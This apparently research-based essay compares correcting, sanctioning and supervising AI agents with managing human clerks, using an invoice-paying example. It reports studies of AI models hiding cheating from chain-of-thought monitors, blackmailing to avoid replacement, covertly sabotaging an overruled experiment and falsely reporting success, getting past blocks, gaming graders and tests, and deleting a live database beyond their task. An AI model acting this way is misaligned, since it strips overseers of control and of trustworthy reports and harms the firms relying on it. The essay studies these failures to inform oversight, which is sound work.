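When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, the models' compliance stayed level or fell slightly. They think the models evaluated the justification and sometimes overrode the rule. A plain instruction may therefore be safer for a fixed limit. Managers are usually told to explain the reason for a rule, and Baum and colleagues want an agent's written agenda to give reasons. Reasons could still help in a case the rule's author didn't anticipate.

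Stored lessons can also do harm, as feedback to people can. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared ways for agents to learn from their own past work. On simulated household tasks, one method of saving lessons raised a Qwen model's success rate from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent but lowered a Llama model's from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent. A faulty lesson can lead to faulty actions, and the agent may then draw the same wrong lesson from the record of those actions. Deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the later ones. The method that did best in seven of nine comparisons kept only records of what had happened, worked out fresh guidance for each task and discarded that guidance afterwards.

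An agent that accepts a mistaken correction may also save the false claim in its notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared two ways of undoing this. For one agent, taking the claim back in conversation reduced later failures from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent, while editing its notes reduced them to 30.3 per cent. If the finance manager gives the agent a wrong rule, she should edit the notes herself.

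Standing instructions need the same upkeep, because agents may follow them long after they go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on software that no longer matched its instruction file. In 20 of 80 runs, the coding agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence stopped the rewriting and raised the share of Codex CLI's choices that matched the existing code from 0.8 to 88.3 per cent. An invoice agent might similarly keep sending large payments for approval to someone who left in June, whereas a clerk would ask who had taken over.

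### Retraining

Retraining changes a model's weights, and the change applies to every copy of the model. If a thousand firms employ clerks who miss double billings, a thousand managers have to correct them, and some of the clerks will forget. If the firms used copies of the same invoice agent instead, the developer could correct them all by retraining the model once, though the retraining could also introduce a new fault in every copy.

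The finance manager can't retrain a model that she rents. A firm that runs an open model has a limited alternative. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen models in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. After a failure, the agent writes a short set of examples of what it should have done. The software uses them to train an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, and loads the adapter again when a similar task comes up. On a set of research questions, success rose by 17 points, from 38.8 to 55.8 per cent. Letting the unmodified agent try up to three times gained 10.9 points, so much of the benefit could come from extra attempts.

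The more useful evidence here is that adapters trained only on easier questions raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points. But loading an adapter meant for a different problem made the agent perform worse than it did with no adapter. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on, so the firm would have to retrain it after switching models.

The most prominent recent result on retraining comes from OpenAI, which built a new test after the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. The test uses very hard or impossible hacking exercises, where a model must break into a particular program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while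 GPT-6 Astra never did. The system card gives 55.4 per cent for Sol at maximum reasoning effort and zero for Astra.

OpenAI says it did not build training exercises with planted flags to prepare Astra for this test or to reproduce the incident. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test was meant to show whether that training carried over to an unfamiliar temptation. According to the system card, the test covers only two planted services, in unusually difficult exercises, and a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Astra also often considered whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, so it may not have treated it as ordinary work.

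The result also can't show which change in training reduced the fault, because OpenAI altered much else between the two models, from the pretraining text to how it graded behaviour. The comparison is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce a fault across a whole product, but weaker evidence of how to do it.

### Learning to hide the fault

Penalties in training can teach a model to conceal misconduct. If a grader penalises visible signs of cheating, a model can improve its score by not cheating or by hiding it. Baker and co-authors at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to leave that intention out of its chain of thought and often still cheated.

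Employees learn what not to put in writing. After lawyers read a trader's messages aloud in court, the trader's colleagues may behave better, or they may have the same conversations by telephone. A compliance department that counts incriminating emails would record an improvement either way. Colleagues who switch to the telephone know what they are hiding, but a model can learn to keep misconduct out of view because training favoured it, without any plan to deceive.

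Developers can reduce this risk by penalising the act itself, where they can detect it, and keeping at least one form of monitoring out of the grading. But a model's reasoning may become less informative even if developers don't penalise it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra became better at controlling what it writes there as reinforcement learning went on, and OpenAI is still investigating why. This casts little doubt on the zero in the hacking test, because an attack on a planted server leaves a record whatever the model writes.

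The finance manager could produce a similar effect without any retraining. Suppose the agent reports "delivery note missing, paid anyway", and she tells it to keep such remarks out of the monthly summary. The agent may go on making these payments without reporting them. It would be safer to tell the agent that it shouldn't have paid and ask it to keep reporting exceptions.

### How to tell whether a correction has generalised

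An apology or a good explanation is weak evidence, since the model in Lee's study that most often blamed its own stereotyping also had the worst judgement. The manager needs to see what the agent does with new invoices. She could mix these into its normal work:

- a double billing from a different supplier
- the same trick with a credit note instead of a second invoice
- two genuine deliveries of the same goods at the same price, which the agent should pay
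- a double billing that arrives late in a long batch, after the software has summarised the earlier work

The genuine deliveries matter because an agent that rejects everything resembling a duplicate hasn't learned the rule. She should run each kind of case several times, in new sessions, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. An agent that keeps no notes of the tests can take them repeatedly, whereas a clerk would soon notice he was being tested with double billings.

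The best evidence that a retrained model has learned from correction comes from situations its developer did not train it on, preferably chosen by someone else. OpenAI built two such tests after Astra's training had finished. In the first, a second model blocked an action as unsafe, and Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. In the second, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way past it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent, so the improvement carried over to new situations, but not completely.

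Britain's AI Security Institute found a larger gap when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it's hard to know what it would do in a real one. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

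## Can reward or punishment restrain an agent?

Correcting the clerk tells him what the finance manager wants, but he may still gain by doing something else. Firms use bonuses, warnings and dismissal to change his incentives. The manager can also type "one more mistake and we'll replace you" to an AI agent. Whether this has any effect depends on what the agent could lose and whether the prospect of losing it influences what the agent does.

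### When a threat is enough

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the likely punishment. If the offender is indifferent to risk, the threat deters him when

*pF* > *b*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is what the sanction would cost him, and *b* is what he gains from the offence.

Suppose a supplier offers the clerk $40 to pass an invoice that has no delivery note, and detection would cost him $2,000 in lost bonus and prospects. He loses on average by accepting if the chance of detection is above 2 per cent. The manager checks 20 of 400 files a month, or 5 per cent. If she recognises every bad invoice she checks, his expected loss is $100, so he does better to refuse. If she recognises only one in three, the chance of detection falls to about 1.7 per cent and his expected loss to $33,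 so he does better to accept.

Because of the sanction, checking a few files also helps protect the 380 that nobody checks. If the clerk has already resigned and doesn't need a reference, *F* may be close to zero. At zero, no audit rate deters him, though the manager could still stop every bad payment by inspecting every file.

### People don't only calculate

Daniel Nagin and co-authors tested this account of employees in a field experiment published in 2002. Callers at a telephone fundraising company earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to report pledges that donors hadn't made. The company phoned some donors to check. For the experiment, it varied how many of the doubtful pledges it raised with callers, which changed how strict the monitoring seemed. Some callers made more false claims when monitoring seemed laxer, as Becker's condition predicts. But a substantial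 share didn't respond to the change, and callers who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of laxer monitoring.

Control can also reduce effort. In a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), one person played a worker with 120 points, and another played the manager. Each point the worker gave up earned the manager two. The manager could require a minimum contribution or set no minimum. A purely selfish worker would give only the minimum, or nothing if there was none. Workers gave 17.5 points on average when the manager required at least 10, but 23.0 when the manager set no minimum. Many took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

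Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 476 people in 2012. They also found that control discouraged some workers, but usually not enough to make it counterproductive. A manager of people therefore has good reason to keep auditing, though she should consider how staff will react. An AI agent has no obvious reason to resent an audit, so auditing it may not cause this problem, but it may not deter the agent from misconduct either.

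### What could an agent lose?

Cheong and colleagues argue that the law controls human agents through their self-interest. A broker who cheats a client can lose his income, reputation, property or freedom, and fear of this deters many brokers who might otherwise cheat. An AI agent owns nothing, has no career and can't go to prison, so the punishment term in Becker's model, *F*, is zero.

If they are right, the manager's monthly sample still lets her estimate an agent's error rate and see what to correct. But it doesn't discourage misconduct in the files she doesn't open, the way it would discourage a clerk's, so she would need software that checks or limits every payment.

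Arbel and colleagues think AI agents can have something to lose, even if they feel nothing. By their argument, an agent that pursues a goal competently will refrain from misconduct if the sanction would set the goal back more than the misconduct advances it. Suppose an invoice agent is trying to clear a backlog by Friday. If software returns the whole batch to the queue whenever a delivery note is missing, skipping the notes no longer helps the agent finish.

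That sanction works within a single job, but a later sanction has to reach the same agent. By the time the manager finds a bad payment, the session that made it may have ended, and a punishment would fall on a new session that did nothing wrong. Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies to give courts a lasting target. They expect companies that control their AI systems badly to run out of resources, so the better-organised ones would survive even if fines deterred no individual AI system. The finance manager can't use this approach now because no such companies exist.

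### Threats and tips in a prompt

In a 2025 study by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, neither threats nor tips had a meaningful overall effect on how well AI models answered difficult academic questions. The study tested a belief held by some users that threats work. Aktagon's *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026) quotes Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, as saying that models "tend to do better if you threaten them." The study compared nine threats, tips and similar prompts with a plain one across five models, with nearly 5,000 trials per prompt for each model. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but nobody could predict which prompt would help with which question.

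The practical advice is sound, because if a manager tries a threat once and gets a better answer, the improvement is probably due to chance. But the experiment measured ability more than conduct. Threatening a clerk wouldn't teach him physics, though it might stop him from taking $40 from a supplier. The five models are also old now, and most answered without the long reasoning that current agents use.

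*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tests incentives in a setting closer to a manager's, using 60 tasks of the kind a personal assistant might do. In 240 runs with two models, incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Su argues that such wording isn't really an incentive, because a real one has to depend on verified results and change something the agent uses when it acts, such as its computing budget or its access to tools.

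When Su changed those resources, success on the hardest group of tasks rose from 60 to 100 per cent. A stronger model with more time to think can do better without wanting anything, so this isn't evidence that rewards motivate agents. A clerk who gets a faster computer may also do better, whether or not he sees it as a reward. The set-up with more resources cost 4.8 times as much, so even with perfect success it would cost less per success only if the cheaper set-up succeeded less than 21 per cent of the time. Here the manager would pay more for each success in return for reliability.

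With only 240 runs, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of wording. Su also reports that performance-based allocation cut cheating from 33.3 to 11.5 per cent, but in a simulation whose agents were programmed to respond to incentives. The simulation can help compare incentive schemes, but it can't show that a real language model would respond in the same way. If a real model did respond, a bonus could encourage false reports. In Su's mathematical model, an agent whose bonus depends on its own report does best to report success every time if nobody verifies the report.

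### When replacement is the threat

Dismissal is the strongest sanction most employers have. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what 16 models would do when a fictional company planned to replace them. In one scenario, a model managing the company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and would shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models attempted blackmail even when the replacement would pursue the same goals.

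The models acted as if replacement mattered, whatever produced that behaviour, which seems to contradict the claim that an agent has nothing to lose. But the threat of replacement made their conduct worse, because misconduct offered a way to escape it. The company would have replaced a well-behaved model too, so in Becker's condition the threat increased *b*, the gain from blackmail, without adding a penalty for blackmail.

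An employee who has just learned that he will lose his job poses a similar risk, which is why some firms cancel his passwords before telling him. Because the agent's replacement was already decided, the scenario provides little evidence about a threat to replace an agent only if it misbehaves. The researchers had also removed most of the harmless alternatives, so the rates don't predict how often agents would do this at work. The finance manager can still take the same precaution as with staff, by withdrawing the agent's access to payments before news of its replacement reaches the inbox it reads.

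*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since substantially reduced misconduct in the original blackmail tests. It also describes new simulated cases in which a restriction led to concealment. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on a research project, objected to a planned experiment. The project leader overruled it and removed its permission to post in the discussion channel. Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would notice and restart it. So it secretly replaced a file to make the experiment appear to run normally while doing nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the leader asked specific questions about the run.

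Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although several often stopped or changed the experiment and told the team. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, and Gemini mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, the case shows that a model can take the chance of detection into account, as Becker's offender does, and respond by hiding its actions better. Threatening a model with punishment in such a situation could make concealment more attractive unless the manager also improves her checks.

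### Does one agent's failure deter the others?

A firm that dismisses a clerk for taking bribes hopes to deter his colleagues. Agents that share a record of their work can also see what happened to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of seeing this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. The agents could cheat by submitting work that passed an automatic check without properly solving the problem.

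Nearly every agent copied a teammate's cheat if the record labelled it as accepted. Most also copied it if the record was identical except that it labelled the cheat as rejected. In a version where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. The habit carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work.

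Rejection is a mild sanction, since a rejected agent loses only the credit for its answer. Vaid's results don't rule out deterrence by a heavier penalty, if anyone can devise one. But they give the manager a reason to keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read, because the example itself seems to have done much of the harm. Among clerks, by contrast, publicising a case of fraud may deter more people than it teaches to cheat.

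### How a penalty in training differs

Developers penalise models during training, and the penalties can work. Unlike a threat at work, however, a training penalty has its effect before the agent starts the job, so nobody has to threaten the agent later. Similarly, a person brought up to return lost wallets may hand one in when nobody is watching, without considering the chance of arrest.

Becker's inequality still helps explain what training will favour. Suppose a model gets one point when its code passes a test. Honest attempts pass 60 per cent of the time and cheating always passes, so cheating gains 0.4 points on average. If the grader catches one cheat in ten and deducts *F* points, cheating scores less on average than honest work only when 0.1 × *F* > 0.4, so *F* must be greater than 4. If the penalty is smaller than that, training will tend to make cheating more common, whether or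 not the model has these figures or does the calculation.

However, the distinction between a trained disposition and a calculation isn't always clear. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied models that try to work out what a grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

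To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders preferred a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the developer's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the first copy used the style 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 50 points. If neither authority's preference affected the model's coding style, the gap would be near zero.

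The gap grew during reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. By a late stage, the model's willingness to keep a promise to its supervisor also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues used versions from a training run without safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently. Still, the finding shows how a penalty can produce something close to the calculating clerk. Such a model might behave well where it expects someone to score its work and badly elsewhere, so the manager has reason to avoid obvious gaps in her checks.

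Accidentally rewarding one kind of misconduct can lead to others. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model received hints about how to cheat and then practised in real coding exercises. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage. According to thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, this wider misconduct disappeared when the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, even though the model still learned to cheat. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to break rules in general only if cheating is against the rules. Companies get into similar trouble when they forbid a sales tactic but pay bonuses for it.

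### How much models differ

If dispositions do much of the work that sanctions do for people, the manager's choice of model matters a great deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
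|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that cheated when it was asked to free some space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Other agents tampered with the program that scored their work.

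All the models faced the same scenarios and penalties, so the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent must come from the models themselves, including how their developers trained them. The manager could reduce cheating far more by switching models than by using any wording that Meincke and colleagues or Su tried. A company can rarely compare two human applicants this way, because it can't put both through the same temptations dozens of times.

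Small differences in the ranking mean less. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its uncertainty range runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. A model can also do well on one kind of temptation and badly on another. GPT-6 Astra, which predates the model at the top of the table, never went after the forbidden flag in OpenAI's test. But *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it attempted unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors in AISI's simulations. The finance manager should give more weight to tests that resemble paying invoices, and run some of her own.

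### Where sanctions can still work

The companies that build and deploy agents do have money and reputations to lose. Suppose a fault in an invoice agent costs each of 1,000 customers $300 a year. No customer can fix it alone, but the vendor could fix it for $100,000. If the vendor has to pay for all the harm, it owes $300,000 and has good reason to fix the fault. If only one customer in five can prove what caused the loss, the vendor expects to pay $60,000 and saves money by leaving the fault in place. If half can prove it, the vendor expects to pay $150,000, so the repair is worthwhile.

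Fault is difficult to prove when so many companies shape an agent's behaviour. Cheong and colleagues point out that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a harm resulted from poor testing, from a risk that the developer knew about and ignored, or from a restriction that it added to prevent something worse. An employer is normally liable for harm that its staff cause in the course of their work, but Cheong and colleagues think courts would struggle to apply this rule to AI providers. Courts decide whether an employee was acting within his job partly by asking whether he was pursuing a purpose of his own, and it is unclear how to apply that test to an agent.

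They cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as a model for the easier rules of proof they recommend. The directive covers defective products, including software, and applies to those that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In the example's terms, it raises the share of victims who can collect. But it compensates individuals for injury and for certain damage to property and data, so it wouldn't repay a wholesale firm that lost money to a false invoice.

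The firm that deploys an agent may also be liable for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the same principle could cost a firm far more if its agent misinformed thousands of customers.

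Exposure can also change what developers do. In September 2026, after investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed such severe misalignment, and it added tests for the behaviour. Fear of liability may have had little to do with this, but unlike its models, the company had customers and a reputation to protect.

The finance manager's most direct sanction is her contract with the software company. She can ask the company to repay any payment made outside the agent's written limits, and to keep records that would settle a dispute. She can also insist on the right to leave without penalty if a new version does worse on her tests. If the company refuses all of these terms, her firm bears the loss, and she can set the agent's payment limit with that risk in mind.

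## Does an agent say when it is unsure, and stop to ask?

The finance manager can get compensation for a bad payment under a contract, but she would rather the invoice agent asked her before paying. She expects the same of her clerk, although people often don't speak up when they are unsure either.

### Why people stay silent

In a 2003 interview study by Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, 85 per cent of the 40 employees interviewed could recall at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Most often, they feared being seen negatively, for instance as troublemakers. Some worried about retaliation or damaging a relationship, and others thought speaking up would change nothing. The figure doesn't show how often people keep quiet, since a single occasion was enough to count.

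Subordinates are more likely to stay silent when their superiors have much more authority than they do. In 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife without clearance while another airliner was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane had left. The captain answered firmly that it had, nobody in the cockpit pressed the point, and the collision killed 583 people. Airlines later trained crews to challenge their captains. In a survey of pilots and doctors that Bryan Sexton and colleagues published in 2000, 97 per cent of pilots rejected hierarchies in which senior staff aren't open to input from juniors, but only 55 per cent of consultant surgeons did.

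An AI agent has no career or friendships to protect and starts a new session with no memory of a snub from the last one, but training could still make it stay silent if graders score finished work above a question. Agents may also defer too readily. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a test in which agents answering astronomy questions could consult a specialist model that was worse at the task than they were. They rarely turned it down, perhaps because they assumed a specialist would be more accurate, or because they never tried answering the questions themselves.

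Employees also keep quiet about their colleagues' misconduct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) searched about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits. They found only three to six cases where an agent considered whether to alert a human to other agents' misconduct, and none where an agent did so.

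### Noticing doubt, reporting it and stopping

To escalate a doubtful invoice, an agent has to notice that it is unsure, say so, and hold the payment until someone answers. It can fail at any of these steps. It might overlook a supplier's new bank account and so have nothing to report. It might notice the change but leave it out of its report because its training favoured confident answers. Or it might write "bank details differ from last month" in its report and pay anyway. Confessions could help with reporting, but a confession made after the payment can't stop it.

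Researchers measure how reliable a model's stated confidence is by its calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose two agents each process 400 invoices and state how confident they are about each one.

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Correct, well-calibrated agent | Correct, overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 297 | 270 |
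| 80% | 60 | 48 | 36 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 18 |

The manager tells both agents to refer any invoice they are less than 90 per cent confident about. Each refers 100 invoices. The well-calibrated agent leaves three errors among the 300 it handles alone, while the overconfident one leaves 30.

To help a manager choose which answers to check, an agent's confidence must be well calibrated and also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. An agent that states 91 per cent confidence on every invoice, and gets 91 per cent of them right, is well calibrated, but the manager can't use its confidence to decide which invoices to check.

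*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 hard programming tasks. After a model finished a task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
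| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The agents' estimates barely separated good work from bad. Given one successful and one failed piece of work, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the successful one higher about 58 per cent of the time, Claude 55 per cent and Gemini 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This is a bigger problem than steady overconfidence, which a manager could correct by subtracting about 40 points.

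Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell as the job went on in 97 per cent of runs, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both good and bad work. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points and roughly doubled the cost of the review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this prompt lowered confidence in good and bad work equally.

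Newer models have replaced all three and may do better. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, from October 2026, also finds that agents overestimate their own scores on average, but by less when they have more information about the task.

People are overconfident too. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted they would finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. A manager learns over the years how much to add to a particular colleague's estimates. She can do this with an agent as well, but has to learn the adjustment again when the vendor changes the model.

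### Why scoring can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none, so to maximise its score it should always guess.

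Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One says "I don't know" to the other 30. The other guesses, gets six right and wins by 76 points to 70, even though it has given 24 wrong answers. If each wrong answer cost three points, the guesser's score would fall to four. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*),

which is 75 per cent for a three-point penalty.

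Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few separate tests of honesty can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They don't measure how much overconfidence the current scoring causes. If they are right, though, a penalty for wrong answers could teach a model to admit ignorance, even without the stake in the outcome that leads Aghion and Tirole's subordinate to admit it.

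### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks in which part of the instructions (the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent could do) was removed or made vague. The models ran in four software products that turn a model into an agent. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the products and 26.6 per cent in the fourth.

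Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues used results from the same tasks with full instructions to estimate how much answers would have raised success. When the instructions omitted the goal, answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When the instructions omitted the limits, the rise would have been only from zero to 3.2 per cent, because agents rarely asked about limits. A clerk would also break rules that nobody had told him, so the fairer test is the one where the instructions mentioned the limits but left them ambiguous. Agents still broke the limits in 53 per cent of those runs, and answers to their questions would have raised success by only three percentage points.

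Agents seem to ask when they can see a specific gap in their instructions. In Ji and colleagues' tests of maintenance jobs, agents asked a question in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model and software. They asked more often when it was unclear which file or server the user meant, but hardly more often when a mistake would do greater damage. Ji and colleagues propose that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while danger alone does not.

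How often a model asked also depended on the software it ran in. One model asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex but 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking anything. Stopping this way avoids a mistake, but the user gets neither the work nor a question to answer.

Counting an agent's questions doesn't show whether it asked the right ones. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent had to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told how quick a stop had to be. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps. Every gap had to be realistic, prevent a correct result unless resolved, and have one clear answer that the agent couldn't guess or look up.

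Trinh and colleagues scored agents on recall, the share of gaps they asked about, and precision, the share of their questions that addressed a gap. Their combined score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either part is low. An agent that finds four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions has 80 per cent recall but 8 per cent precision, and scores 14.5 per cent. These are the results for the database tasks, where a model passed if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

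| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4 per cent of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The drop is so large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of spotting each of four gaps would spot all four only about 41 per cent of the time. Ordinary work usually has fewer gaps.

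Most of the gaps showed up only after work began. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the request but not open the database, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent. So a manager who asks for questions only before the work starts won't hear about most of the gaps.

In everyday use, agents sometimes stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Of its stops, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 per cent to clarify a vague request, 12 per cent to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11 per cent to get approval.

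Anthropic sees this as a sign of some calibration, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures also omit cases where Claude should have asked but didn't.

### The PocketOS deletion

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports Jeremy Crane's account of an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, the small company he founded, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem without asking anyone, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Railway's system carried out the deletion without a confirmation step, wiping the live customer database and the backups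 stored with it in about nine seconds.

The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway had other backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

When Crane confronted the agent, it quoted what appears to have been an instruction never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and "didn't verify". Because the agent wrote this explanation afterwards, it is weak evidence that the agent knew it was unsure when it went ahead. The agent may not have registered any doubt until Crane challenged it, in which case an instruction to ask when unsure would not have stopped it.

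People make the same mistake. In 2017 an engineer trying to repair a database at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted live data because he was on the wrong server. At PocketOS, other safeguards could have prevented the loss without relying on the agent's judgement. According to Railway, the agent had a key with full permissions and used an old interface that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway has since added the delay. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message.

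### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would be useless. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the work. In money terms, if *q* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if so, and *c* the cost of interrupting the manager, a question that would settle the matter is worth asking when

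*q·L* > *c*.

If the manager's time costs $60 an hour and a question takes her five minutes, *c* is $5.

| What the agent is unsure about | Loss if it guesses wrong | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Which department's budget to charge | $20 | 25% |
| Whether a $400 delivery arrived | $400 | 1.25% |
| Whether a $4,000 payment is going to the right account | $4,000 | 0.125% |

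To use the last threshold, an agent would have to tell a risk of one in 500 from one in 1,000, but the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell success from failure. When a mistake would be serious, the manager does better to require the agent to ask every time.

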